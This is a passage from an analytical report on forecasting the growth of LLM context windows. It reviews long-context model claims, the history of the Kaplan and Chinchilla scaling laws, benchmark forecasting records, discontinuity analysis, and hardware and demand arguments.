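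Subquadratic says that Savant returns its first token in 10.3 seconds for a prompt of one million tokens and in 45 seconds for four million. The wait grows 4.4-fold for a prompt four times as long, whereas the attention computation in an ordinary transformer would grow 16-fold. The company could have shortened the longer wait by assigning more chips, but customers can now repeat the measurement at many prompt lengths, which makes this the easiest of its efficiency claims to check.

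Savant's reasoning scores come mostly from shorter inputs, and none of them measures how well it reasons when its window is full. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents, Subquadratic reports 84.5 per cent for Savant, 84.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 82.2 for Sonnet 5.5. All the models in that comparison have windows of at least one million tokens, and the test has to fit into the smallest. On Fin-RATE, a set of financial tasks, Savant scores 52.2 against Sonnet's 64.8. LongBench v2 includes inputs of up to two million tokens, but the company gives a single score, 68 per cent, for all inputs of 8,000 tokens or more.

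### Protea, Pokee-Isaac and Fern

Refiant AI, a start-up founded in South Africa that compresses AI models, launched Protea in July 2026 in versions with context windows of one, five and ten million tokens. TechCabal, a site that covers African technology, reports that anyone could use it free and without a waiting list. One of the founders said that customers needed models they could "test, break, and build with". Open access is more useful to sceptics than a private beta, but TechCabal's report contains no test scores. Refiant also said that it had an internal prototype that could process 100 million tokens, but it was still exploring how to benchmark it, so that figure describes only the size of the input.

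Pokee-Isaac followed in August with a claimed window of ten million tokens, and Mirendil's Fern in October with the same figure. Mirendil (2026) says that ten million tokens is enough for days of an agent's work, and that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained the underlying model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. If so, a very long window no longer requires the budget of a leading laboratory. Mirendil raised $1 billion in November, a few weeks after announcing Fern.

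Mirendil's scores for Fern are more informative than most because they are broken down by type of task. On RULER at ten million tokens, the company reported 100 per cent for finding a single needle, 90 per cent when there were several keys to tell apart, and 45 per cent for questions that required several steps from one passage to another. These figures are Mirendil's own, but it has little reason to publish a score as weak as 45 per cent unless it is true.

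### Retrieval and reasoning at full length

Some of the gap between Fern's scores is arithmetic, as with the eight poems in MRCR. A model that follows each link correctly 90 per cent of the time completes 66 per cent of four-link chains. Fern's 45 per cent corresponds to about 82 per cent per link, so Fern seems to be worse at following chains than its success with single lookups would suggest.

The errors of Subquadratic's June model support the same conclusion. Even at 128,000 tokens, most of its remaining mistakes on RULER came in tasks that require counting words across the whole text. Such mistakes would be expected from a model that reads a fixed number of positions per token, since those positions can easily cover a single fact but may not cover every word to be counted. Training for retrieval can also damage other abilities. Ramirez and colleagues found that early versions became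 better at retrieval but worse on tests of knowledge, and they had to add training stages to restore the balance.

The Chinese developer MiniMax used a hybrid of linear and full attention in its M1 model, then returned to full attention for M2. In its experiments, hybrids matched full attention on standard tests but fell behind on multi-hop reasoning as the models grew. The supporting software for hybrids was also less mature. MiniMax's models did not have multi-million-token context windows, but its experience suggests that models with attention that uses less compute can do well on standard tests and still perform worse on important tasks.

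Magic's LTM-2-mini appears to be an exception, since it did almost as well with six links as with one. But Magic let the model write out its reasoning, so it could turn a long chain into a series of single lookups. Magic had also trained it on that exact task. Scout is a different kind of exception because it did poorly even at retrieval.

### What rivals did

No leading laboratory has followed these companies past one million tokens with its current flagship. In Subquadratic's chart from December 2026, five competing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have windows of one million tokens. By then Scout had been available for 20 months, long enough for a rival to match its ten million tokens if customers had been asking for them.

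Rivals seem less likely to copy the newer products so soon. Subquadratic hasn't published its selection method, so a rival would have to discover it independently, and Savant had only just gone on sale. Google did invest in Mirendil's $1 billion funding round, but Mirendil said the money was for its AI research tools rather than for longer context windows.

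## How past forecasts from scaling trends turned out

Forecasts of a larger model's loss based on smaller training runs have been accurate when developers kept the training method the same. Forecasts of test scores have been less accurate, and the best-known wrong ones were far too low. Forecasts that extend trends over time have the most uneven record. Epoch AI's trend of thirtyfold annual growth in context windows stopped holding almost at once, but its trend for general capability has held up well so far.

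### How to divide a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the budget is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. On the same budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text.

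Kaplan and colleagues found that when compute (C) is split optimally between model size and training data, loss falls as C^−0.050, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. They also concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but neither trained on more text than GPT-3.

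Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The formula is again a power law, with a constant added. But three ways of analysing the runs all suggested that size and data should grow at about the same rate, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The gap between the two recommendations widens quickly as budgets grow.

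| Increase in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: training text | Hoffmann: size and text, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5.4x | 1.9x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 29x | 3.5x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 155x | 6.5x | 32x |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their forecast by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but was a quarter of the size. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. The test was demanding because one of the three analyses behind the forecast relied on runs with at most a 190th of Chinchilla's compute. But it was a single test, and they acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

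### Why the two answers differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's learning rate schedule had skewed his results. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, showed that this was not the main reason. They reproduced Kaplan's result with small models, then corrected one choice at a time and recalculated the exponent for model size. (Kaplan's figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text in each training step, reduced it to 0.73.)

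| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the work of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the computation by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models. Those models needed extra text to get past warmup, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with model size.

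*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the difference to a similar cause. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with the same omission and at the same small scale, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

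The small models fell on smooth curves despite all these errors. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's method, they fitted a power law with an R² of 0.998 or higher. A good fit therefore did not show that the exponent was right, and the wrong exponent led developers to train models several times too large.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their recommended split of compute increased training text so slowly that limited data alone should eventually keep the loss above the level their compute formula predicted. They calculated that the two predictions would start to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, though the point could be ten times higher or lower. They described this as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher used two thirds of that amount about two years later.

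Kaplan et al. suggested that a model at the collision point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. Their formula for limited data has the loss falling as D^−0.095. If D grows as C^0.27, as in their original split of compute between model size and data, this limit falls as about C^−0.03, much more slowly than the C^−0.050 that the compute formula requires. If D grows as C^0.5, as in the revised split, the limit falls as C^−0.048 and the contradiction almost disappears. The contradiction therefore probably came from the original advice on how to split compute rather than from a limit of language.

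Hoffmann et al.'s estimates have drawn criticism too. Their third method gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size, but its interval of 0.454 to 0.455 excludes both that rounded figure and the 0.49 and 0.50 from the other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the confidence intervals Hoffmann et al. reported.

The Chinchilla study's main recommendation, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the study's parameter counts differ by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the models' dimensions, but refitting the formula with either set gave about the same ratio. They then tested larger, deliberate errors. Multiplying every count by the same number hardly changed the exponent α, but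 adding the same number to every count produced values from 0.20 to 0.48. Kaplan and colleagues made a roughly additive error when they left the vocabulary parameters out of their counts.

Practical advice on training has changed twice, although the shape of the scaling curve has stayed the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run.

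### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, using the formula

L(C) = a · C^b + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

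OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated over a factor of 10,000, much further than the 300-fold step from contexts of 32,768 tokens to ten million, so distance alone is not a reason to reject a forecast. But OpenAI had designed its training system to behave predictably across sizes, trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, and was forecasting a single model it was already building. Nobody has published a comparable set of runs for context length. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to report, and its report leaves out GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

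OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve the programming problems in HumanEval, measured by the average logarithm of its success rate. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. OpenAI says the predictions were very accurate for one group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

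The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have been badly wrong. A model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, ignoring how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, and nothing in the loss had indicated that it would.

### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions from experienced forecasters about the best scores that models would reach on several tests. The 73 forecasters expected 57.1 per cent on MMLU by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Chinchilla's score of 67.6 per cent, published in March 2022, exceeded the June 2023 forecast 15 months early.

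Part of the error came from the new way of dividing compute. Gopher had already scored 60.0, so the forecast for June 2022 was too low even under the old approach. Chinchilla then scored 7.6 points higher with no more training compute. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers would use, but assumed they would divide it as before, would have missed that gain.

The forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was much further off. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, up from about 7. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent that month. Google had taken an existing language model, trained it further on mathematical text, and had it reason in steps. For the best score, it also had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Forecasters couldn't have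 inferred these changes of method from the earlier scores.

Experts were still too cautious several years later. The Forecasting Research Institute compared recent test results with expert forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts were too low for test scores but too high for context windows, so raising every forecast would not correct both errors. Developers keep trying to raise test scores by any available method, so an unexpected method usually pushes scores up. A longer window is only one way to make a model more useful, and a developer can find a better use for the same effort.

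Forecasting a model's task scores from its loss avoids some of the guesswork but is less reliable than forecasting the loss itself. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the other 28 worsened, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much, or showed no trend.

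Small changes in the setup could alter the result. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one collection of training text looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, another test, scores followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in a second study that used fewer answer choices, among other differences. Some of the irregularity may be an artefact. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models in that study were too similar in loss, a problem that also affected OlmPool.

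*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more optimistic evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as they trained on the same data, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ. This can't hold for every long-context task, since TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention but was much worse at retrieval, even though both trained on the same data.

### Trends in capability over time

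METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Growth then proved faster than a doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 146 minutes by November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that model's horizon at 320 minutes. METR later made a correction to its method that reduced recent values by up to 20 per cent, which would still put the horizon at 256 minutes or more.

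In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time also depends heavily on the starting year: 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Later estimates are somewhat slower than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A forecast based on the seven-month trend would have correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing exponentially but underestimated the rate.

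METR's tests then became too easy to settle the question. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that length by March. If the horizon had doubled every four months from there, it would have been about 76 hours by December, which METR's tasks could neither confirm nor rule out. A flat line on the chart might mean that progress had stopped, or only that the tests didn't include enough hard tasks.

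Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Starting from that score, the best model in September 2026 would have scored about 166 at the new rate and about 158 at the old one. GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

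The new rate was based on data through December 2025, so only the following nine months are a true test of the forecast, but it passed. Epoch AI had used a similar method for context windows, so the different outcomes suggest that the choice of what to forecast mattered more than the statistical method. Developers can raise a broad index in many ways, and they all compete to do so.

### Curves that change slope

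A single power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so it can't describe a curve that bends. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can. With one bend, or break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as training data, and y is the measured result. The break is at x = d. The part of y that scaling can remove falls with exponent c₀ well below the break and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

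The formula gave the best extrapolation of the five that Caballero and colleagues compared on 69 per cent of image tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks. But it could not predict a sharp break from data that ended before the break. In one experiment, they trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. To extrapolate the curve correctly, they needed results from training sets as large as 720 examples. Even with simulated data that contained no noise, they needed points up to 415.

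The same problem could occur with context. In the illustrative curve used earlier, the removable loss falls with an exponent of 0.3. If the exponent dropped to 0.1 at two million tokens, with a fairly sharp break (f = 0.1), the removable loss at one million tokens would change by about 0.002 per cent, which no experiment could detect. At ten million tokens, it would be 38 per cent higher than on the original curve.

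Caballero and colleagues applied their formula to context length and report an accurate extrapolation. The data came from a model that answers questions about stories, tested at four lengths from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. They had to hold back at least one of the four points to check the forecast, which left at most three for the fit. The formula with one break has six constants, so many curves would pass through three points exactly. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens at a million tokens.

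### Which of these problems affect window length

The trend in context window length changed slope in May 2024, and nothing in the earlier data showed when the change would come. Collecting more data from before the change, the usual remedy, wouldn't have helped predict it.

A new method can also raise the limit. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much design choices help predict ordinary test scores, using 92 open models and 12 tests. Adding details of the architecture and training data to the number of parameters and tokens improved the predictions by 3 to 28 per cent. The models differed in many ways at once, so the study can't prove which choices caused the differences in scores. Method can affect the size of context windows even more than it affects test scores. Any forecast based on Google's earlier models would have been far too low, because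 the window grew 34-fold between two generations of Gemini.

Test ceilings affect measurements of usable context but not the stated window, because every test has a longest input and a highest possible score, while a specification can list any number. Fiction.liveBench reached its limit on input length, and single-needle tests reached their limit on scores.

Parameter counts are the closest precedent for context windows levelling off. The largest conventional language models grew about threefold in the two years between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG. At that rate, they would have had nearly five trillion parameters by early 2026. Developers could have tried to build models that large, but Chinchilla had shown that a smaller model could produce better results with the same compute. Even DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, uses fewer parameters for each token than Chinchilla did.

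The comparison also shows that a quantity can start growing again when a new design reduces the computation it requires. V4-Pro has three times as many total parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG, but it uses only a minority of them for each token. Sparse attention similarly uses only part of the context for each token. To get today's parameter counts right, a forecaster in 2022 would have needed to predict the adoption of designs like V4-Pro's, which could not be inferred from the trend in earlier counts.

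## The case for a trend and the case for jumps

A chart of past releases can forecast context windows only if the next increases resemble the earlier ones. If they depend on new inventions, the chart can't predict when the next increase will come. Records rise in steps even when progress is steady, so telling a trend from jumps requires comparing the size of each step with the progress before it.

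### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) is a study of past technologies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It measures jumps by counting how many years of progress at the previous rate a new record represents, then subtracting the years that actually passed since the last record. Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress, so the jump is 95 years.

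For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, the size of the jump is

J = log(L₁ / L₀) / log g − T

L₀ and L₁ are the old and new records, g is the yearly growth factor before the step, and T is the number of years between the two records. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if its researchers judge that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new record to fall clearly outside it.

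Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress, and 12 contained a large and robust one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of messages by 2,085 years' worth of progress. On average, only 1.4 per cent of new data points in these trends were large, robust jumps, but they supplied 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these rates as a loose upper bound.

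AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in the image-recognition results of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group calls the base rate for large jumps "extremely low" and finds no convincing argument for a higher rate in AI, though it considers the question open.

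AI Impacts found jumps more often in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton a person can gin in a day. Of 16 product features, 13 had a jump of at least ten years and 11 had a large one. Of six measures of product performance, two had a jump and none had a large one. Window length is a feature, while usable context is closer to performance, so this thin evidence suggests that stated windows will be more prone to jumps than usable context.

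### Context windows on the same scale

ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens in November 2022, and Anthropic offered 100,000 in May 2023, two months before it released Claude 2. If windows normally double every year, that increase would take about 4.6 years. The increase from 200,000 tokens to one million would take 2.3 years at the same rate, but less than six months at Epoch AI's rate of thirtyfold a year. The table subtracts the time that actually passed and also includes the slower of Rickard's two rates.

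| Step | Time between records | Jump if windows double every two years | Jump if they double every year | Jump at 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 to 100,000 (May 2023) | 6 months | 8.7 years | 4.1 years | 0.4 years |
| 200,000 to 1 million (February 2024) | 3 months | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 0.2 years |
| 2 million to 10 million (April 2025) | 11 months | 3.7 years | 1.4 years | −0.4 years |

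None of these steps reaches ten years, so none counts as even a moderate discontinuity. If each of the ten steps in the record had a 1.4 per cent chance of being a large, robust jump, the chance of seeing at least one would be only 13 per cent. The last entry is negative because Llama 4 Scout arrived later than a thirtyfold trend predicted. Magic's apparently unreleased model, with a context window of 100 million tokens, would just pass the ten-year mark at the slowest rate.

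The size of the first jump also depends on the starting point. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* gives ChatGPT's original window as 8,192 tokens, which reduces the jump from 4.1 years to 3.1 if windows double every year. OpenAI also announced a version of GPT-4 with a 32,768-token window in March 2023. If that was the previous record, the jump shrinks to about 1.4 years.

The choice of growth rate matters more. Thirtyfold a year is a poor baseline for judging the jump to one million tokens, because Epoch AI fitted that rate to data that include million-token models, so the jump helped create the trend that makes it look ordinary. Among models in Epoch AI's data from before late May 2024, context windows grew 14-fold a year. At that rate, going from 200,000 to one million tokens would take about seven months, but it took three.

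Fitting a different kind of curve can change whether a step counts as a discontinuity. From 2018 to 2022, OpenAI's windows grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, an average of 896 tokens a year. If that growth had continued in a straight line, reaching 100,000 tokens would have taken another 107 years, so the step to that length counts as a large discontinuity. A straight line is a bad description of windows that doubled with each release, but AI Impacts found that the choice of curve also mattered for the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships. The tonnage shows eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress against the usual trends and none against a hyperbolic curve.

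A flat baseline causes the opposite problem. OpenAI's longest window grew by 0.2 per cent between April 2025 and September 2026. If that is the earlier trend, an ordinary doubling to 2.1 million tokens would count as a jump, because it would equal more than 400 years of growth at that rate.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If the norm is growth of 2 per cent a year, a fivefold increase equals 81 years of progress. If the norm is a doubling each year, a developer would have to lengthen its window more than a thousandfold at once to gain ten years. By this test, none of these increases was extraordinary compared with the telegraph, but a forecaster who missed one would still have been wrong by a factor of five or more.

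### Many small advances

The case for a trend rests on the many separate improvements that lengthen context windows. Position encodings, faster attention implementations, smaller caches and better training data each contribute a little, and their effects multiply. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes gradual progress as a series of S-shaped curves that merge as people invent component technologies. Each technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and another takes over.

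Context windows grow much more steadily through many small improvements than through a few large ones. Sixteen improvements of about 15 per cent each multiply the window tenfold, just as a single tenfold improvement does. If improvements arrive at random and average 16 a year, a year's total will typically differ from that average by about four, or 25 per cent. If they average one a year, it will typically differ by one, or 100 per cent. Similarly, sudden drops in the loss on single tokens add up to a smooth average.

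Competition adds to the case for a trend. In a 2021 debate about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that when many well-funded people pursue the same goal, somebody usually builds a mediocre version before anybody builds a good one. Long windows fit this pattern fairly well. Scout accepted ten million tokens in 2025 but used them badly. Fern accepted the same number in 2026, and in its developer's own tests, it could find single facts but often failed to connect them.

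Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate, objected that people find the right curve to extrapolate mostly with hindsight. Context windows are a good example. In 2023 a forecaster could have found some support in the data for a doubling every two years, a doubling every year or much faster growth.

Christiano's argument also depends on people competing to increase the quantity in question. Developers compete to make useful models, and they can use a technical gain for something other than a longer window. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about a hundredth of the cache memory per token that Llama 3.1 405B needs, but its window is only about eight times as long. The small advances continued after 2024, but they reduced the resources that long contexts need without making the longest ones longer. Technical progress can therefore be smooth while window length stays flat.

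### Hardware

Another argument for a trend is that memory limits the window, so windows will grow as chips improve. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of this argument to Patel in February 2026, calling longer context an engineering problem rather than a research problem. A developer has to train the model on longer texts and then find enough memory for the KV cache when serving it.

Nesov, the LessWrong commenter whose memory figures appeared earlier, made the same argument with numbers in 2025. A worker who takes in 30,000 tokens a day would take in 15 million in 500 days, which is long enough to become good at most jobs. He thought the memory in newer systems would make context windows of that size feasible.

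If a developer kept the same model design and number of users and used all its new memory for longer context, it could go from one million to 15 million tokens in one year and nine months at the 4.7-fold annual growth implied by Nvidia's original plans. With the smaller memory that Nvidia has reportedly tested, this would take up to two years and nine months. On this view, a forecaster would need to work from chip roadmaps rather than from the context windows of past models.

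But the leading laboratories didn't lengthen their context windows as memory grew. If they used the extra memory for larger models and more users instead, the simple forecast fails, because window length depends on how developers divide the memory. More memory alone also wouldn't make a prompt 15 times as long practical, because full attention would need 225 times as much computation.

Even if windows did follow hardware, they would inherit its steps, such as the move from eight linked chips to 72.

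### Removing one limit at a time

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, thinks existing methods are near their limit. In a February 2026 interview with Latent Space, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he says today's windows are far too short, but that scaling up quadratic attention will not get them to a billion tokens. He says a million tokens "kind of pushes what you can do", and that going much further would take improvements in both algorithms and systems.

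Gemini's history suggests that a new architecture can raise the limit suddenly. When the interviewers asked Dean for an example of a benchmark that had inspired a change of architecture, he named the long-context ability of Gemini 1.5. Google's context window grew 34-fold with that generation.

The main weakness in this argument is that removing one limit usually exposes another. A window can be no longer than the tightest of several limits allows:

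L = min(L_arithmetic, L_memory, L_training)

A hypothetical model might be limited to two million tokens by computation, five million by memory and eight million by its training. If a new technique reduced the computation needed for attention enough to allow 200 million tokens, memory would still limit the window to five million, a 2.5-fold increase instead of a hundredfold one. Subquadratic's trouble with memory and number formats above eight million tokens is a real example on a smaller scale.

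How much a technique lengthens the context window therefore depends on how far away the next limit is, which outsiders can't see. For Google in early 2024, it must have been far away. By 2026 developers had used many of the easier ways to save memory and computation, which might mean the next limit is closer, though no published measurement shows this.

Dean's own goal is also to give the "illusion" that a model attends to trillions of tokens, rather than to lengthen the window. A system would narrow a huge collection down to the relevant documents, much as a search engine does. In the interviewers' summary, such a process ends with 117 documents. If this works, people could get most of what they want from a billion-token window while the window stays at a million.

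### Demand and substitutes

Perhaps context windows have stopped growing because customers don't need longer ones. LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models*, a price-comparison page, lists 196 models with windows of a million tokens or more. A developer gains little attention by matching them and would have to pay for more memory to exceed them.

A single person also produces text slowly. Shawn Wang, one of Dean's interviewers, estimated that someone who talked for eight hours a day would generate at most about 100,000 tokens daily, so a million tokens would hold ten days of speech. Dean replied that the calculation changes when the material is video from many people. For ordinary office work, retrieval and summaries cover many of the remaining cases at a lower price.

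However, poor quality may be causing the weak demand. In The Decoder's *Deepmind expert says trimming documents improves accuracy despite large context windows*, Google DeepMind researcher Nikolay Savinov explains that tokens compete for a model's attention, so more attention to one part of the context means less for the rest. He recommends including only relevant material. Customers who follow that advice will send short prompts and appear not to want long ones, but they might send everything if models used long inputs reliably.

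Laboratories may also need long contexts for their own research, and this demand would not show up on a price list. Epoch AI points to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeded. Longer tasks produce longer attempts, and another model may need a long context to check the result. If a research project takes months to show whether an idea was good, the training system must run many long attempts to find one success.

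It would take time as well as money. Epoch AI quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who calls the wait for long-running experiments the strongest reason to expect slow AI progress. A laboratory that has to wait weeks to see whether a training method works can try only a few a year.

The demand argument explains the flat period better than the other three because it accounts for why windows stayed the same size while costs fell. But it is an after-the-fact explanation, and it doesn't specify how much cheaper or better long contexts must become before developers offer longer windows. A forecaster who accepts it should expect a plateau that could end abruptly if a popular product needs more than a million tokens.

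### Forecasts that have come due

One of the earliest public forecasts did fairly well. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, asked in *When will a large language model with a context window* (2023) when a model with a context window of at least five million tokens would be freely accessible to anyone. The question opened in October 2023, when the longest window on the market was 100,000 tokens. An early copy of the page shows a median forecast of 6 April 2025 from ten forecasters, and a later copy shows 23 September 2025 from twelve.

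Meta released Scout in April 2025, so the earlier median was correct to the month if downloading a model counts as free access. That is debatable, because few people own the hardware to run Scout at full length, and LM Market Cap lists it at only 1.3 million tokens. If the question required a service that anyone could use, the first clear case was probably Refiant's Protea in July 2026. That is close to the later forecast's upper quartile of 19 July 2026, the date by which forecasters gave the event a 75 per cent chance of happening. Under either reading, a dozen people forecasting in 2023 were more accurate than a projection made in 2025 from a thirtyfold trend, though partly because one company chose to release an unusually long window.

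Kai Williams made the clearest correct prediction. Before the start of 2026, he wrote in Understanding AI that there was an 80 per cent chance the leading models' windows would stay at around one million tokens during the year. He had noticed that GPT-5.2 had a shorter window than GPT-4.1 and that Google's longest window had shrunk. The typical window did grow in 2026, as OpenAI's flagship went from 400,000 tokens to about a million, but by December no leading flagship had more than 1,050,000. One correct forecast at 80 per cent is weak evidence of skill, but Williams gave a reason for his forecast, and the trend's advocates were wrong.

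Epoch AI's forecast is harder to score because it set no date. Some time after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Epoch wrote that very long contexts could let models keep learning on the job, and that the consequences could arrive "very soon" even at a fraction of the recent growth. It thought that 40 million tokens, 40 times the usual window, might hold several months of work experience. At thirtyfold a year, windows would reach that size in 13 months, or by about autumn 2026. At threefold a year, they would take about three years and four months, until around the end of 2028. The fast version of the forecast has failed. The slow version is still possible, but windows at the leading laboratories aren't growing even threefold a year.

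In the podcast interview that Google's *Listen to a podcast deep dive on long context in Gemini models* (2025) announced on 2 May 2025, Savinov expected ten million tokens to become commonplace as costs fell, but thought 100 million would need further research advances. A year and a half later, a few companies offered or claimed ten million, but no leading laboratory sold it with its current flagship. He gave no deadline, so this doesn't make his prediction wrong, though it is late compared with the pace of earlier growth. His distinction allows both sides to be right, since falling costs could gradually bring ten million tokens while 100 million would still need an invention.

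### Forecasts still open

Amodei told Patel that nothing prevents longer contexts from working, and that Anthropic was developing them. He also said there was a "good chance" that the industry would solve continual learning, the ability of a deployed model to keep learning, within a year or two, and named longer context as one way to do it. That puts the deadline between February 2027 and February 2028. His company sells long contexts, and he admitted that he no longer follows the technical details of serving them.

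Patel objected that windows had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly that range since. This understates the progress, because several developers already offered windows of a million tokens. His stronger objection was that people report worse performance when the context gets very long. Amodei suggested that this happens when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it at long ones, which would make it fixable with more engineering.

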